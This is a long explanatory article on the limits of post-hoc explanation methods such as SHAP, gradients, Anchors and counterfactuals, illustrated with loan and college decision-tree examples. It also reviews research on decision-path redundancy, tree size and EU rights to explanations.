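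Knowing the output wouldn't help the applicant, because the income part is 0.5 at an income of 50 in all four rows. A second explanation for a slightly different income would help, because in an additive model like this one, the difference between the two income scores gives the change in output. The theorem is about the scores for a single input, which are what an applicant normally receives.

### Why the slope does better

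The gradient at the explained input depends only on the model's behaviour there, so the model's behaviour at incomes of 20 or 80 can't affect it. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because the gradient isn't complete, meaning that the slopes don't generally add up to the difference between the output and the average. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the correct answer for sufficiently small changes, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail however small the change is.

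How small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect depends on how quickly the slope changes. The function x³ − x has a slope of −0.25 at x = 0.5. Moving to 0.6 lowers the output from −0.375 to −0.384, consistent with the negative slope, but moving to 0.9 raises it to −0.171. The gradient is also useless for the loan tree because it is zero even for the applicant with an income of 41, who is close to losing the loan.

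### Do ordinary models behave this badly?

The proof uses contrived models whose behaviour is fixed at 50 and then changed at 20 and 80 to produce a particular score. Credit models aren't trained this way. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee that these methods will reveal the effect of a small change, but it doesn't show that SHAP usually misleads people about the models they use.

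Bilodeau and colleagues give an average-case result for one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x. If the average output over the reference population is zero, the attribution score equals the output, x(axⁿ⁻¹ − 1), while the slope is naxⁿ⁻¹ − 1. For positive x, the two have opposite signs whenever axⁿ⁻¹ lies between 1/n and 1. They prove that, under their conditions, the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. Their proof gives a rate of about 0.286, but it assumes a baseline mean of zero, a condition the result should have stated.

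The function x³ − x belongs to this family. With a reference population spread evenly from −1 to 1, its average output is zero. At x = 0.8 the score is −0.288 but the slope is +0.92, so raising x slightly would raise the output. Over the range from −1 to 1, the score has the opposite sign to the slope exactly half the time, which is no better than guessing. The curve is an ordinary one that rises, falls and rises again, although a family of polynomials is very different from a trained network.

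Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested the explanations at 20 test inputs. One task was to judge whether changing a feature would move the output in the desired direction (recourse, in the loan setting). The other was to judge whether the model relied on a spurious feature, one it should ignore. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case.

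The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The theorem doesn't apply to them because none of them is a complete method. But they didn't do better consistently, so an individual applicant can't rely on them.

These results largely answer the objection for neural networks and for questions about small changes. SHAP did not do well on trained networks, though the theorem alone left open the possibility that it would fail only on odd ones. The results are weaker evidence about other models, such as the large collections of trees that many lenders use, and they don't cover readers who see scores for many inputs or who know something about the model's shape.

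### Running the model instead

As an alternative, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the exact question and then running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. If an applicant wants to know what would happen at an income of £39,000, one extra run is enough. To check whether the decision changes between £36,000 and £46,000, a bank could test incomes in £100 steps, which takes 101 runs.

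Questions about many features at once need more model evaluations. In the paper's example, which has ten features, a 5% change, and a 1-Lipschitz model (one whose output never changes by more than its input does), the answer takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. That is about a third of the 59,049 points in a grid with only three values per feature, and a bank's own computer could get through 20,000 loan decisions quickly. The same number would be slow with a very large model and expensive for anyone who pays per query. The smoothness condition also matters, because if a model's output can jump, as the loan tree's can, the tests could miss a refusal between any two tested points.

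Querying the model directly gives the applicant each answer to their question, whereas SHAP would average the answers into one number per feature. However, the applicant usually has no access to the model, so the bank has to run the queries or let the applicant run them. Querying also shows the reader the model's output instead of having them predict it. Someone who learns that the model refuses at 39 knows that for certain, but may be no better at predicting the next case on their own.

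### Irrelevant features with the largest scores

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva also criticise Shapley values, but they use logic instead of the hypothesis tests that Bilodeau and colleagues used. Their article *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a small decision tree that a college might use to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The tree predicts 1 for every honours student. For other arts students, it predicts 7 if they come from an urban household and 4 if they don't. For everyone else, it predicts 0.

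For an honours science student from an urban household, losing honours status would change the prediction from 1 to 0, but changing only the household or only the field of study would leave it at 1. The table gives the exact SHAP scores, using a reference population in which the 12 possible students are equally likely. The last column is for a second tree, which is the same except that it predicts 3 and 2 for the non-honours arts students instead of 7 and 4.

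| Feature | Prediction if only this changes | Score, first tree | Score, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | 0 | +0.28 |
| Urban household | 1 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Studies science | 1 | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Anyone who read the first tree's scores and expected features with larger scores to matter more would be wrong about all three changes. The honours score is zero because two effects cancel. Fixing honours status lowers the average prediction across all students from 17/12 to 1, but raises the average among science students from 1/2 to 1. In the second tree, honours status ranks first, even though the two trees' predictions match for this student and for anyone who differs from this student in a single feature. As in Bilodeau and colleagues' proof, the scores change because the trees' predictions differ for students further away, who differ from this student in at least two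 features.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, define relevance using sets of features that guarantee a prediction. Such a set is irreducible if removing any feature destroys the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set, and irrelevant otherwise. Here the only irreducible set contains just honours status, so household and field are irrelevant. Changing an irrelevant feature on its own never changes the prediction, so the definition is useful for questions about one change at a time.

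The fault is common in small models. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every function of four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. In more than 99% of them, an irrelevant feature could get a score other than zero, and in more than 55%, an irrelevant feature could outrank a relevant one. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score. These are the percentages of functions that show the fault for at least one input, so they don't give the chance that a particular explanation is wrong.

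Huang and Marques-Silva also proved that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a yes-or-no model in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. Their four-feature example outputs 1 only if the fourth feature is "yes" and exactly one of the other three is "no". When all four are "yes", the output is 0. Switching any one of the first three would change the output to 1, yet each of them scores about −0.12, while the fourth scores +0.17 even though switching it would leave the output at 0.

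These examples all have a handful of discrete values, but SHAP can also mislead on smoother models. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two continuous features between −0.5 and 1.5. The output equals x₁ whenever x₁ is at least 0.5, and depends on x₂ otherwise. At the input (1, 1), raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and raising x₂ has no effect. The SHAP scores are 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, which is the wrong order for predicting the effect of a small change. This model has a jump at x₁ = 0.5, but Létoffé et al. also give a continuous model with the same averages, and therefore the same scores. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) contains further proofs of this type, including one in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score.

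These faults occur in exact Shapley values. The standard software usually approximates these values, which adds a separate source of error. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that the SHAP tool's ranking of features almost never matched the ranking from an exact calculation.

### Replies from SHAP's side

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a feature can decide a prediction and still get a Shapley value of zero. One objection is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, so a mismatch between them is not evidence against Shapley values. The paper responds that it is hard to imagine any meaning of the score under which a zero for such a feature wouldn't mislead people. It also notes that early advocates of Shapley values promised that features with identical influence on a prediction would get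 equal contributions.

The reply seems right about what the scores mean. The college's tree does use the field of study for some students, and SHAP guarantees a zero only for features that never affect the output. An "irrelevant" feature can also matter after another change. If the science student loses honours status, a switch to arts raises the prediction from 0 to 7. In their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) similarly argue that attributions have meaning only relative to their mathematical assumptions, including the reference, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. But even if the scores are correctly defined, a zero for honours status misleads a reader who wants to know what happens if one detail on the form changes.

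Some criticisms of SHAP don't count against it when the goal is to predict the model's output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome the model is trained to predict. But a model may use such a variable, for instance to cancel out noise in another feature. Changing the variable would then change the model's output, so someone trying to predict that output would want to know about it.

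Létoffé and colleagues quote recent authors who acknowledge the criticisms of SHAP but defend it on more practical grounds, pointing to its demonstrated effectiveness, its contribution to discoveries in science and business, and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of work that relied on SHAP. That request probably goes too far, since a scientist can use SHAP to pick out a promising feature and then test it by other means. But that doesn't show that an applicant can use the scores to predict a decision. The critics have also had trouble persuading their peers. NeurIPS, which had published SHAP, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and Huang and Marques-Silva recommend that readers look at the public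 reviews.

### Corrected scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the faults to v(S), the average output when the features in S are fixed, and not to Shapley's formula for dividing it up. *The Explanation Game* (2025) replaces v(S) with a function that is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. In the college example, any set that includes honours status guarantees the prediction and no other set does, so honours status scores 1 and the other two features score 0. More generally, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

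This correction fixes the ranking but not the prediction of small changes. In the loan example, the applicants with incomes of 41 and 59, both with a debt of 5, would still get the same scores as each other. Each would get one half for income and one half for debt, because neither feature guarantees approval alone but the two together do. The corrected scores also can't be negative, so they don't show whether increasing a feature would help or hurt.

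Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, a tool for computing the corrected scores, with the standard SHAP tool on 11 datasets. They scored how far the two agreed on the top five features, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which fits the average of 0.05 on one dataset with boosted trees (a large collection of trees trained in sequence) and 0 on images of handwritten digits. But the averages for the two datasets with single decision trees were 0.84 and about 0.7, so the tools often agreed on the simplest models. The disagreement also doesn't show which tool is more useful to a person predicting the model, because the study didn't test that. For complex models, nuSHAP checks its guarantees only against a sample of inputs, so it would miss any exception outside the sample.

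*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) instead compares the explained input with a chosen counterfactual and divides the difference in the model's output among the features, so a distant reference population no longer affects the scores. If an applicant's income fell from 41 to 39 and their debt from 5 to 4, it would attribute the loss of the loan to the fall in income. But the bank must already have run the model on the changed application, as it must when SHAP uses a single applicant as its reference.

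## When an explanation narrows down what the model does elsewhere

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that no way of reading SHAP scores can guarantee a correct answer about the effect of a small change. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues ask more broadly whether an explanation rules out anything about the model's decisions on other inputs. They consider gradients, Anchors and counterfactuals as well as SHAP. The paper first appeared in August 2025. The November 2026 version redefines "informative" in a way that the authors find easier to interpret and that strengthens their negative results.

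### Comparing what was possible before and after

The definition starts from what the reader already knows about the model, expressed as a class F of possible models. For example, an applicant might know only that the bank uses a decision tree. When the bank approves the applicant, they can discard every tree that would have refused them. When they receive an explanation, they can also discard every tree for which that explanation would be wrong. If f is the bank's model, x₀ is the applicant and E is the explanation, the models that remain at each stage are

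F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

Günther and colleagues then draw a random sample S of new inputs and compare the combinations of outputs that each set of models could produce on it. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, F_explain can produce fewer combinations than F_predict. It is uninformative if, for practically every sample of any size, it rules out no combinations.

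Suppose an applicant knows that a bank approves everyone above a single income threshold, and that incomes in the reference population are spread evenly from 0 to 100 (in thousands of pounds). The bank approves the applicant, whose income is 41, so the threshold is at most 41. For two new applicants with incomes of 20 and 35, the bank might still approve both, refuse both, or approve only the one on 35. The applicant then gets a SHAP score of 0.3 for income. SHAP scores add up to the model's output (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) minus the average output, so the average must be 0.7. The bank therefore approves 70% of the population, which puts the threshold at 30. The explanation is informative because it leaves only one of the three combinations, in which the bank refuses the applicant on 20 and approves the one on 35.

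An explanation that only repeats the decision leaves both sets the same, so it is useless by this definition even though it is faithful. The gradient of a decision tree is also useless, but less obviously so. It is zero unless one of the tree's thresholds falls exactly on the applicant's income or debt, so a gradient of zero does rule out some trees. But moving the threshold very slightly in any of those trees produces one that has a gradient of zero and makes the same decisions for all the new applicants in a sample. The definition therefore compares outputs on new inputs instead of checking whether the explanation rules out any models.

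### What each kind of explanation rules out

The table shows the main theorems. The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions on any path.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | a tree of unlimited depth | a tree with a stated maximum depth |
| Anchor with a precision below 100% | a tree of unlimited depth | a tree with a stated maximum depth |
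| Anchor with a precision of 100% | – | a tree of any depth |
| Gradient | differentiable, even with a limit on its slope | differentiable, with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of unlimited depth, or any continuous function | a tree with a stated maximum depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

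The proof for SHAP relies on how little of the model the scores depend on. They depend on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the applicant. A random new applicant almost never has exactly the same income or the same debt, to the last penny. So Günther and colleagues can take any list of new applicants, choose any decisions for them, and put a tiny box around each one in which the tree makes the chosen decision. The boxes slightly change the average output, and an adjustment in some other region restores it. The new tree gives the original applicant the same decision and the same SHAP scores, whatever decisions it makes for the people on the list. (There is a small exception that the theorem should have stated. If outputs cannot exceed 1 and the average is exactly 1, practically everyone must get a 1.)

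This construction needs many leaves, and a tree with a maximum depth of K has at most 2^K of them, or eight for a depth of three. Günther and colleagues place the new applicants so that a tree needs all its leaves to produce a particular combination of decisions. It then has none left for adjusting the average, so it cannot match the average that the scores imply. The explanation therefore rules out a combination that was possible before.

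SHAP can also be uninformative for simple models if the features are closely related. In one of the paper's examples, two features always have the same value in the data. SHAP still combines one person's first feature with another person's second, so the scores depend on the model's outputs for people who don't exist. The reader then learns nothing from the scores about the model's outputs for real people, even knowing that its average output is zero and that it is constant on every cell of a known grid.

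The argument for Anchors is similar. If a rule has 95% precision, a deep enough tree can put tiny boxes around any new applicants the rule covers and give them the opposite decision, as long as the exceptions make up 5% of the rule's region in total. A rule with 100% precision has no exceptions, so the reader knows the decision throughout its region.

Gradients fail because a slope can change very quickly. Take a linear credit score that rises by 0.02 for each extra thousand of income. Subtracting a ripple of 0.001 × sin(40 × (income − 41)) never moves the score by more than 0.001, but it changes the slope at an income of 41 from +0.02 to −0.02. A limit on the slope would not exclude this ripple, since the slope stays between −0.02 and 0.06, but a limit on how fast the slope changes would. If the slope is 0.02 at the applicant's income and can't change by more than 0.001 per thousand, then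 earning 5 thousand more raises the score by 0.1, give or take at most 0.001 × 5² / 2 = 0.0125.

This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' result that the gradient is accurate for small enough changes, because a reader who knows only that the model is differentiable cannot tell whether a £100 rise is small enough.

A counterfactual lets us predict the model's output throughout the area around an input only if it is the nearest input with a different class. In the loan tree from the worked example, the bank refuses an applicant with an income of 41 and a debt of 15, who could get the loan by bringing their debt just below 10. If no approved case is nearer than that (counting a thousand of debt the same as a thousand of income), the bank must refuse everyone within 5 of this applicant, including someone with an income of 44 and a debt of 12. For the refused applicant with an income of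 59 and a debt of 15, the nearest approval is at an income of 60, so refusal is guaranteed only within 1 of that applicant. Nearest counterfactuals therefore distinguish these two applicants, even though their SHAP scores are identical.

A counterfactual that may not be the nearest shows the decision at only one point, and a deep tree could give a different decision at every point around it. A limit on how fast the output can change helps here too, if the explanation includes the counterfactual's score. If the bank approves scores of at least 0.5, the counterfactual scores 0.6, and changing income by 1,000 changes the score by at most 0.02, then the bank would still approve the counterfactual after a change in income of up to 5,000.

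Collecting explanations for many inputs does not fill these gaps in the negative cases. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of them is still uninformative, because a model from a rich enough class can satisfy each explanation by changing its outputs on only a tiny part of the input space. Overlapping Anchors are an exception. Suppose a rule with 95% precision covers 1,000 people, so 50 of them do not get the decision it predicts. If a narrower rule for the same decision covers 200 of those people with 75% precision, all 50 are among those 200, and the other 800 must all get the predicted decision.

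### The reader has to know that the model is simple

Under this definition, whether an explanation is informative depends on what the reader knows about the model. If a bank uses a tree with three questions but tells applicants only that it uses a tree, its SHAP explanations are as uninformative as those of a bank with an enormous tree. To make them informative, the bank also has to tell applicants that the tree has at most three questions.

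This weakens the case for explaining a small tree with SHAP. A bank that can truthfully promise that its model is a tree with at most three questions per path could show people the tree, unless it wants to keep it secret. It could also give each applicant their decision path, which is in effect an Anchor with 100% precision and is informative even if the reader doesn't know the tree's depth. A bank with a black-box model would struggle to offer the same guarantee, because the Anchors software estimates precision from sampled inputs. If the model refuses all 300 inputs sampled from a region, it could still approve 1% of the region, since a sample of that size would miss those cases about 5% of the time.

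Knowing that the model is simple is also not enough to predict what it will do. SHAP is informative for trees with a maximum depth of three, including the loan tree. Yet the approved applicants with incomes of 41 and 59 get the same SHAP scores, although only the first would lose the loan if their income fell by 2. The scores match for any reference population, because the tree treats incomes of 41 and 59 identically at every level of debt.

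Even an applicant who knows the general form of the tree may be unable to tell from the scores where they stand relative to its thresholds. With the six-person reference population from the worked example, the scores of the applicant with an income of 41 and a debt of 5 depend on the tree's decisions in eight cases: the six reference people, the applicant, and someone with the applicant's income and a debt of 15. None of them has an income between 30 and 41. If the bank lowered its first threshold from 40 to 38, all eight decisions and both scores would stay the same, but the applicant would now keep the loan if their income fell by 2. The decision path would change from "income is at least 40" to "income is at least 38".

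The definition is easy to meet because an explanation only has to rule out one combination of decisions for some samples, and those samples may be very large and very unlikely. A boosted model that sums 100 trees of depth three is equivalent to one tree with a depth of at most 300, so SHAP is informative for a reader who knows only this maximum depth. But the proof would need a sample of roughly 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) new applicants. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary for a good explanation but by no means sufficient.

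### Where "uninformative" is too harsh

An explanation can fail this test and still help people make good predictions, because the framework counts a combination of decisions as possible unless the explanation rules it out with certainty. Suppose a 95% Anchor predicts refusal, and a reader guesses "refuse" for 20 random applicants whom the rule covers. The reader should get about 19 right. The chance that the model approves all 20 is 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶, but that outcome still counts as possible under the framework. Similarly, subtracting the scores in a SHAP explanation from the prediction gives the model's average output. If that average shows that the bank approves 98% of people, "approve" is a good guess for a new applicant. Günther and colleagues would like to extend the framework to conclusions that hold with high probability, but leave this to future research.

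The framework also leaves out some of the questions that applicants are most likely to ask. It tests explanations on random new inputs, which almost never match the applicant exactly on any continuous feature. But an applicant who wonders about a pay rise is asking about someone with a higher income and exactly the same debt. Some counterfactual software changes one feature at a time and finds the smallest change that reverses the decision. If that change is 5, the applicant can be certain that no smaller change to a single feature would have worked. The paper classes these explanations as uninformative for complex models, because the inputs that the search covers have zero total probability.

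The same gap explains a result by Günther and colleagues, who prove that SHAP is uninformative for additive models whose components are trees of unlimited depth. Comparing two people's income scores still works in such a model, but it helps only with new applicants whose income exactly matches one of theirs.

These objections matter less for SHAP than for the other methods. In the six-person example, the reader could not answer a question about a single feature from the SHAP scores, and could be certain only of the average approval rate. But calling Anchors and single-feature counterfactuals "uninformative" seems misleading if the reader wants to predict a model and can accept an occasional mistake or a narrow question.

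The theorems cover only tabular data, and most of them assume continuous features, but many credit records include categories such as housing type. The theorems also don't measure how much a reader learns from an explanation or show how to extract that information. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code. They are concerned with high-stakes decisions, where the recipient needs a reliable conclusion.

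### Explanation Cards

If a guarantee about the model is missing, the bank could provide one with the explanation. Günther and colleagues propose this in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. An Explanation Card supplements an ordinary explanation with information about where it remains valid and plain instructions on what the recipient may conclude from it. Their card for SHAP includes the plot with an envelope described earlier for the heart disease model.

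The card for counterfactuals uses the example of an imaginary loan applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in an account. The bank refuses the loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. This plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be acceptable and that the suggestion will still hold when the applicant is two years older, but a counterfactual doesn't support either assumption. The applicant may also assume that the same advice applies to people in similar circumstances.

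These assumptions can fail in ordinary models. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest of 20 trees to predict whether Californians have a high income. For one person, working more hours than the counterfactual suggested would have made the prediction unfavourable again.

Their example of a loan card uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit dataset. The card contains the following information:

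- The system refused the loan because the applicant has no savings, and the applicant should open a savings account and build up 100 Deutschmarks.
- This advice stays valid as long as the savings are above 100 Deutschmarks and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or number of dependants, may alter the decision.
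- Similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have savings below 100 Deutschmarks get the same refusal and the same advice.

A reader can predict from this card that someone who saves 150 Deutschmarks and changes nothing else will get the loan, and so will someone who also moves house. The card doesn't show what happens if they open a checking account. It is also unclear about age, which was the imaginary applicant's problem. The conditions on the advice don't mention age, but the description of similar applicants only covers ages up to 26.5, so a 26-year-old who needs a year to save the money can't tell whether the advice will still apply.

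To produce the card, Günther and colleagues used a standard search program to find the counterfactual, then looked up the tree leaf it falls into. The conditions on the path to that leaf define a box in which every applicant gets the loan. For the last item on the card, they took the refused applicant's own leaf and kept the part from which the suggested change leads into that box.

The most useful parts of the loan card are decision paths in plain English. This is a good way to present a tree, and it describes a branch that leads to approval, which the applicant's own path does not. But the method depends on having a tree to read. For a neural network, the bank would have to prove that the decision stays the same throughout a region of inputs, or estimate this from samples and lose the certainty that makes the card informative.

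A second card comes from a tree of depth 10 that predicts income. Its advice for a person with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. The advice still holds if the person works longer hours, but not if they go beyond a master's degree. Stating that limit is useful because most people would have assumed that a doctorate would do at least as well.

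For SHAP, the corresponding guarantee is that the scores vary little within a stated region. If the scores can't change by more than 0.2 in total, neither can the prediction. If one patient in the region has a predicted risk of 0.7, every other patient in it has a predicted risk between 0.5 and 0.9. As with the envelope, the reader learns more about the model from the added guarantee than from the scores.

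Günther and colleagues have not tested the cards on users. They leave it to future work to study how people interpret explanations and whether the cards reduce misreadings. They cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues as evidence that people find counterfactuals easier to understand as regions than as single points. The theorems show that a card can contain enough information to support a correct prediction, but they don't show whether applicants would make that prediction.

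### Explanations in EU law

EU law gives people some rights to explanations of this kind. Under Article 86 of the AI Act (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), a person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) says that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but that the rules for them apply only from 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* places the postponed requirements in a different chapter from Article 86, but that chapter also includes the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much use Article 86 will be to loan applicants before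 then. The General Data Protection Regulation already applies, and the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) interprets its right to information about automated decisions. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. But the national court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual does this, and so does a decision path shown with the branches that lead to approval. A list of SHAP scores does not seem to, because it doesn't show which changes would have reversed the decision.

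## Limits of decision paths: redundant conditions, tree size and imitation trees

In the loan example, one refused applicant's decision path contained a redundant condition. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) show in *On Explaining Decision Trees* that this happens even in trees that cannot be made smaller.

Their simplest example is a tree for the function "x₁ or x₂", which is true when at least one of its two inputs is true. The tree tests x₁ first and outputs "true" if x₁ is true. Otherwise it tests x₂ and outputs its value. An input with x₁ false and x₂ true therefore follows the path "x₁ is false and x₂ is true, so true". The first condition is redundant, because x₂ being true is enough to guarantee the output. Yet the tree needs both tests, since removing either would change some of its outputs.

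### Finding a minimal sufficient reason

A sufficient reason is a set of conditions that guarantees an input's class. It is minimal if removing any condition would break that guarantee. For the input above, the minimal sufficient reason is "x₂ is true". Huang and Marques-Silva later used these minimal, or irreducible, sets to define relevant features.

An input can follow only one path through a tree, so every path that ends in a different class must contradict the input's path somewhere. A condition on the input's path can be dropped if the remaining conditions still contradict all of those other paths.

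Izza and colleagues work through a tree that outputs "true" when x₁ and x₂ are both true, or when x₃ and x₄ are both true. One of its paths is "x₁ is true, x₂ is false, x₃ is true and x₄ is true, so true". Four paths in the tree end in "false":

| Path to "false" | Features on which it contradicts the original path |
|---|---|
| x₁ false, x₃ false | x₁, x₃ |
| x₁ false, x₃ true, x₄ false | x₁, x₄ |
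| x₁ true, x₂ false, x₃ false | x₃ |
| x₁ true, x₂ false, x₃ true, x₄ false | x₄ |

Only x₃ contradicts the third path and only x₄ contradicts the fourth, so both must stay. Between them they also contradict the first two paths, so x₁ and x₂, half of the original path, are redundant.

The same test shortens a path in the loan tree. An applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 15 follows the path "income is at least 40, debt is at least 10, and income is at least 60, so approve". Two paths end in refusal, one for incomes below 40 and one for incomes from 40 to under 60 with a debt of 10 or more. An income of at least 60 rules out both, so it is a sufficient reason for approval by itself.

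Izza and colleagues drop whole features from a path instead of single thresholds. Their test would remove nothing from the path of the refused applicant with an income of 41 and a debt of 15, because income and debt both matter, even though the condition "income is at least 40" is redundant. Their counts of redundant paths therefore leave out redundant thresholds on features that matter.

### How common redundant paths are

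Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with Interpretable AI, a commercial tool that aims for readable trees, and ITI, an older program. They limited Interpretable AI to six questions per path, while ITI had no such limit. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees were redundant. On a lending dataset the figures were 73% and 69%, and the redundant paths covered 80% of all possible inputs with either program. On average, the test removed a quarter of the features from those paths. Across the 30 datasets for which the paper gives details, that average ranged from 9% to 65%.

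The reduction can be much larger in deep trees. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reduced one path of length 40 to five or six features. Some of this reduction may come from counting features instead of conditions, because a deep path can test the same feature several times. A path can also have more than one minimal sufficient reason, and one path of length ten had 39.

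Better learning algorithms don't eliminate redundant conditions. An algorithm designed to find the best small tree produced a tree for predicting rearrest in which three of the five paths contained redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues also prove that redundancy is unavoidable for some functions, such as one that is true when at least one of m features is true. In whatever order a tree tests the features, it must continue until it finds a true one. Its longest path to "true" therefore has m conditions, although the last one is enough.

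### What a reader would get wrong

A reader of a redundant path is likely to assume that every condition matters. Given "x₁ is false and x₂ is true, so true", they might predict that making x₁ true would change the output, but it wouldn't. In another example from Izza and colleagues, a tree predicts whether people will play tennis, and one path is "humidity is high and the outlook is overcast, so play". A reader might expect a different prediction on a less humid day, but the tree predicts "play" whenever the outlook is overcast.

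Seeing the tree's other branches would correct these mistakes, but reducing the path to a minimal sufficient reason removes only some of them. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are both true, the path "x₁ is true, so the output is true" is already minimal. Yet the output would still be true if x₁ became false, because x₂ is true.

Redundancy also depends on the order of the questions. If the tree for "x₁ or x₂" tested x₂ first, it would make the same predictions, but the input with x₁ false and x₂ true would get the one-condition path "x₂ is true". *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) proposes a logical representation of a tree that does not depend on this order. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a fast check for whether two trees always agree. It looks for two paths, one from each tree, that the same input could follow to different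 classes.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving succinct explanations. This seems fair for an applicant who receives only a path, but too strong for someone who has the whole tree. Removing the redundant conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI, so a bank that sends out decision paths has little reason to leave them in.

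### Why size matters

Each question in an ordinary decision tree compares one feature with a fixed number, so a tree can only approximate a sloping boundary with steps. The linear formula from the worked example has such a boundary, because it approves anyone for whom 0.02 × income − 0.03 × debt − 0.2 is at least 0.5. An applicant with no debt needs an income of 35 thousand, and each extra thousand of debt raises the required income by 1.5 thousand.

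A tree can imitate this formula by dividing debt into equal bands and setting one income threshold in each. If applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 30 to 70 and their debts from 0 to 20, a tree with n bands gives a different result from the formula for 18.75/n per cent of applicants.

| Debt bands | Leaves | Applicants for whom tree and formula disagree | Most questions on a path |
|---|---|---|---|
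| 2 | 4 | 9.4% | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.7% | 3 |
| 19 | 38 | 1.0% | 6 |
| 188 | 376 | 0.1% | 9 |

Even in the largest of these trees, an applicant can find their decision by answering nine questions. But to see how income trades off against debt, which the formula expresses in one line, they would have to compare 188 thresholds.

Trees trained on real data can be much deeper. One of the ITI trees had 9,969 nodes (questions and leaves together) and a depth of 60. Such a tree still gives an exact answer for every input, but tracing a path through it is slow, and people make mistakes, as a later section describes.

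Researchers who want readable trees therefore limit their size. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) measures size by the number of leaves, citing evidence that people understand trees with fewer leaves better. One study it cites also found that, among trees with the same number of leaves, people rated deep trees as more interpretable than shallow ones. This may be because a long, thin tree resembles a list of rules in which the first few rules decide most cases.

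### Whether small trees are less accurate

Part of the reputation of small trees for inaccuracy comes from how programs usually build them. The standard method is greedy, choosing the best first question, then the best question on each side, without checking whether a worse first question would lead to a better tree. An optimal method instead searches for the tree that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

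If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases. Studies cited by Babbar and colleagues found that optimal trees were on average 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones, and up to 10 points more accurate on some datasets.

Optimal search is slow, so Babbar and colleagues developed SPLIT. It searches thoroughly near the root, where a bad question does the most damage, and assumes greedy choices further down. It can then replace the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and a fully optimal method took about 1,000 seconds to reach a similar result. SPLIT's trees had at most five questions per path.

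These small trees also compare well with other readable models on classification tasks. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, with ordinary trees limited to a depth of six. On the 79 classification datasets, the scores of most methods, including greedy and optimal trees, overlapped widely, although the explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, had a slight lead. On the 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, trees did clearly worse than the best methods.

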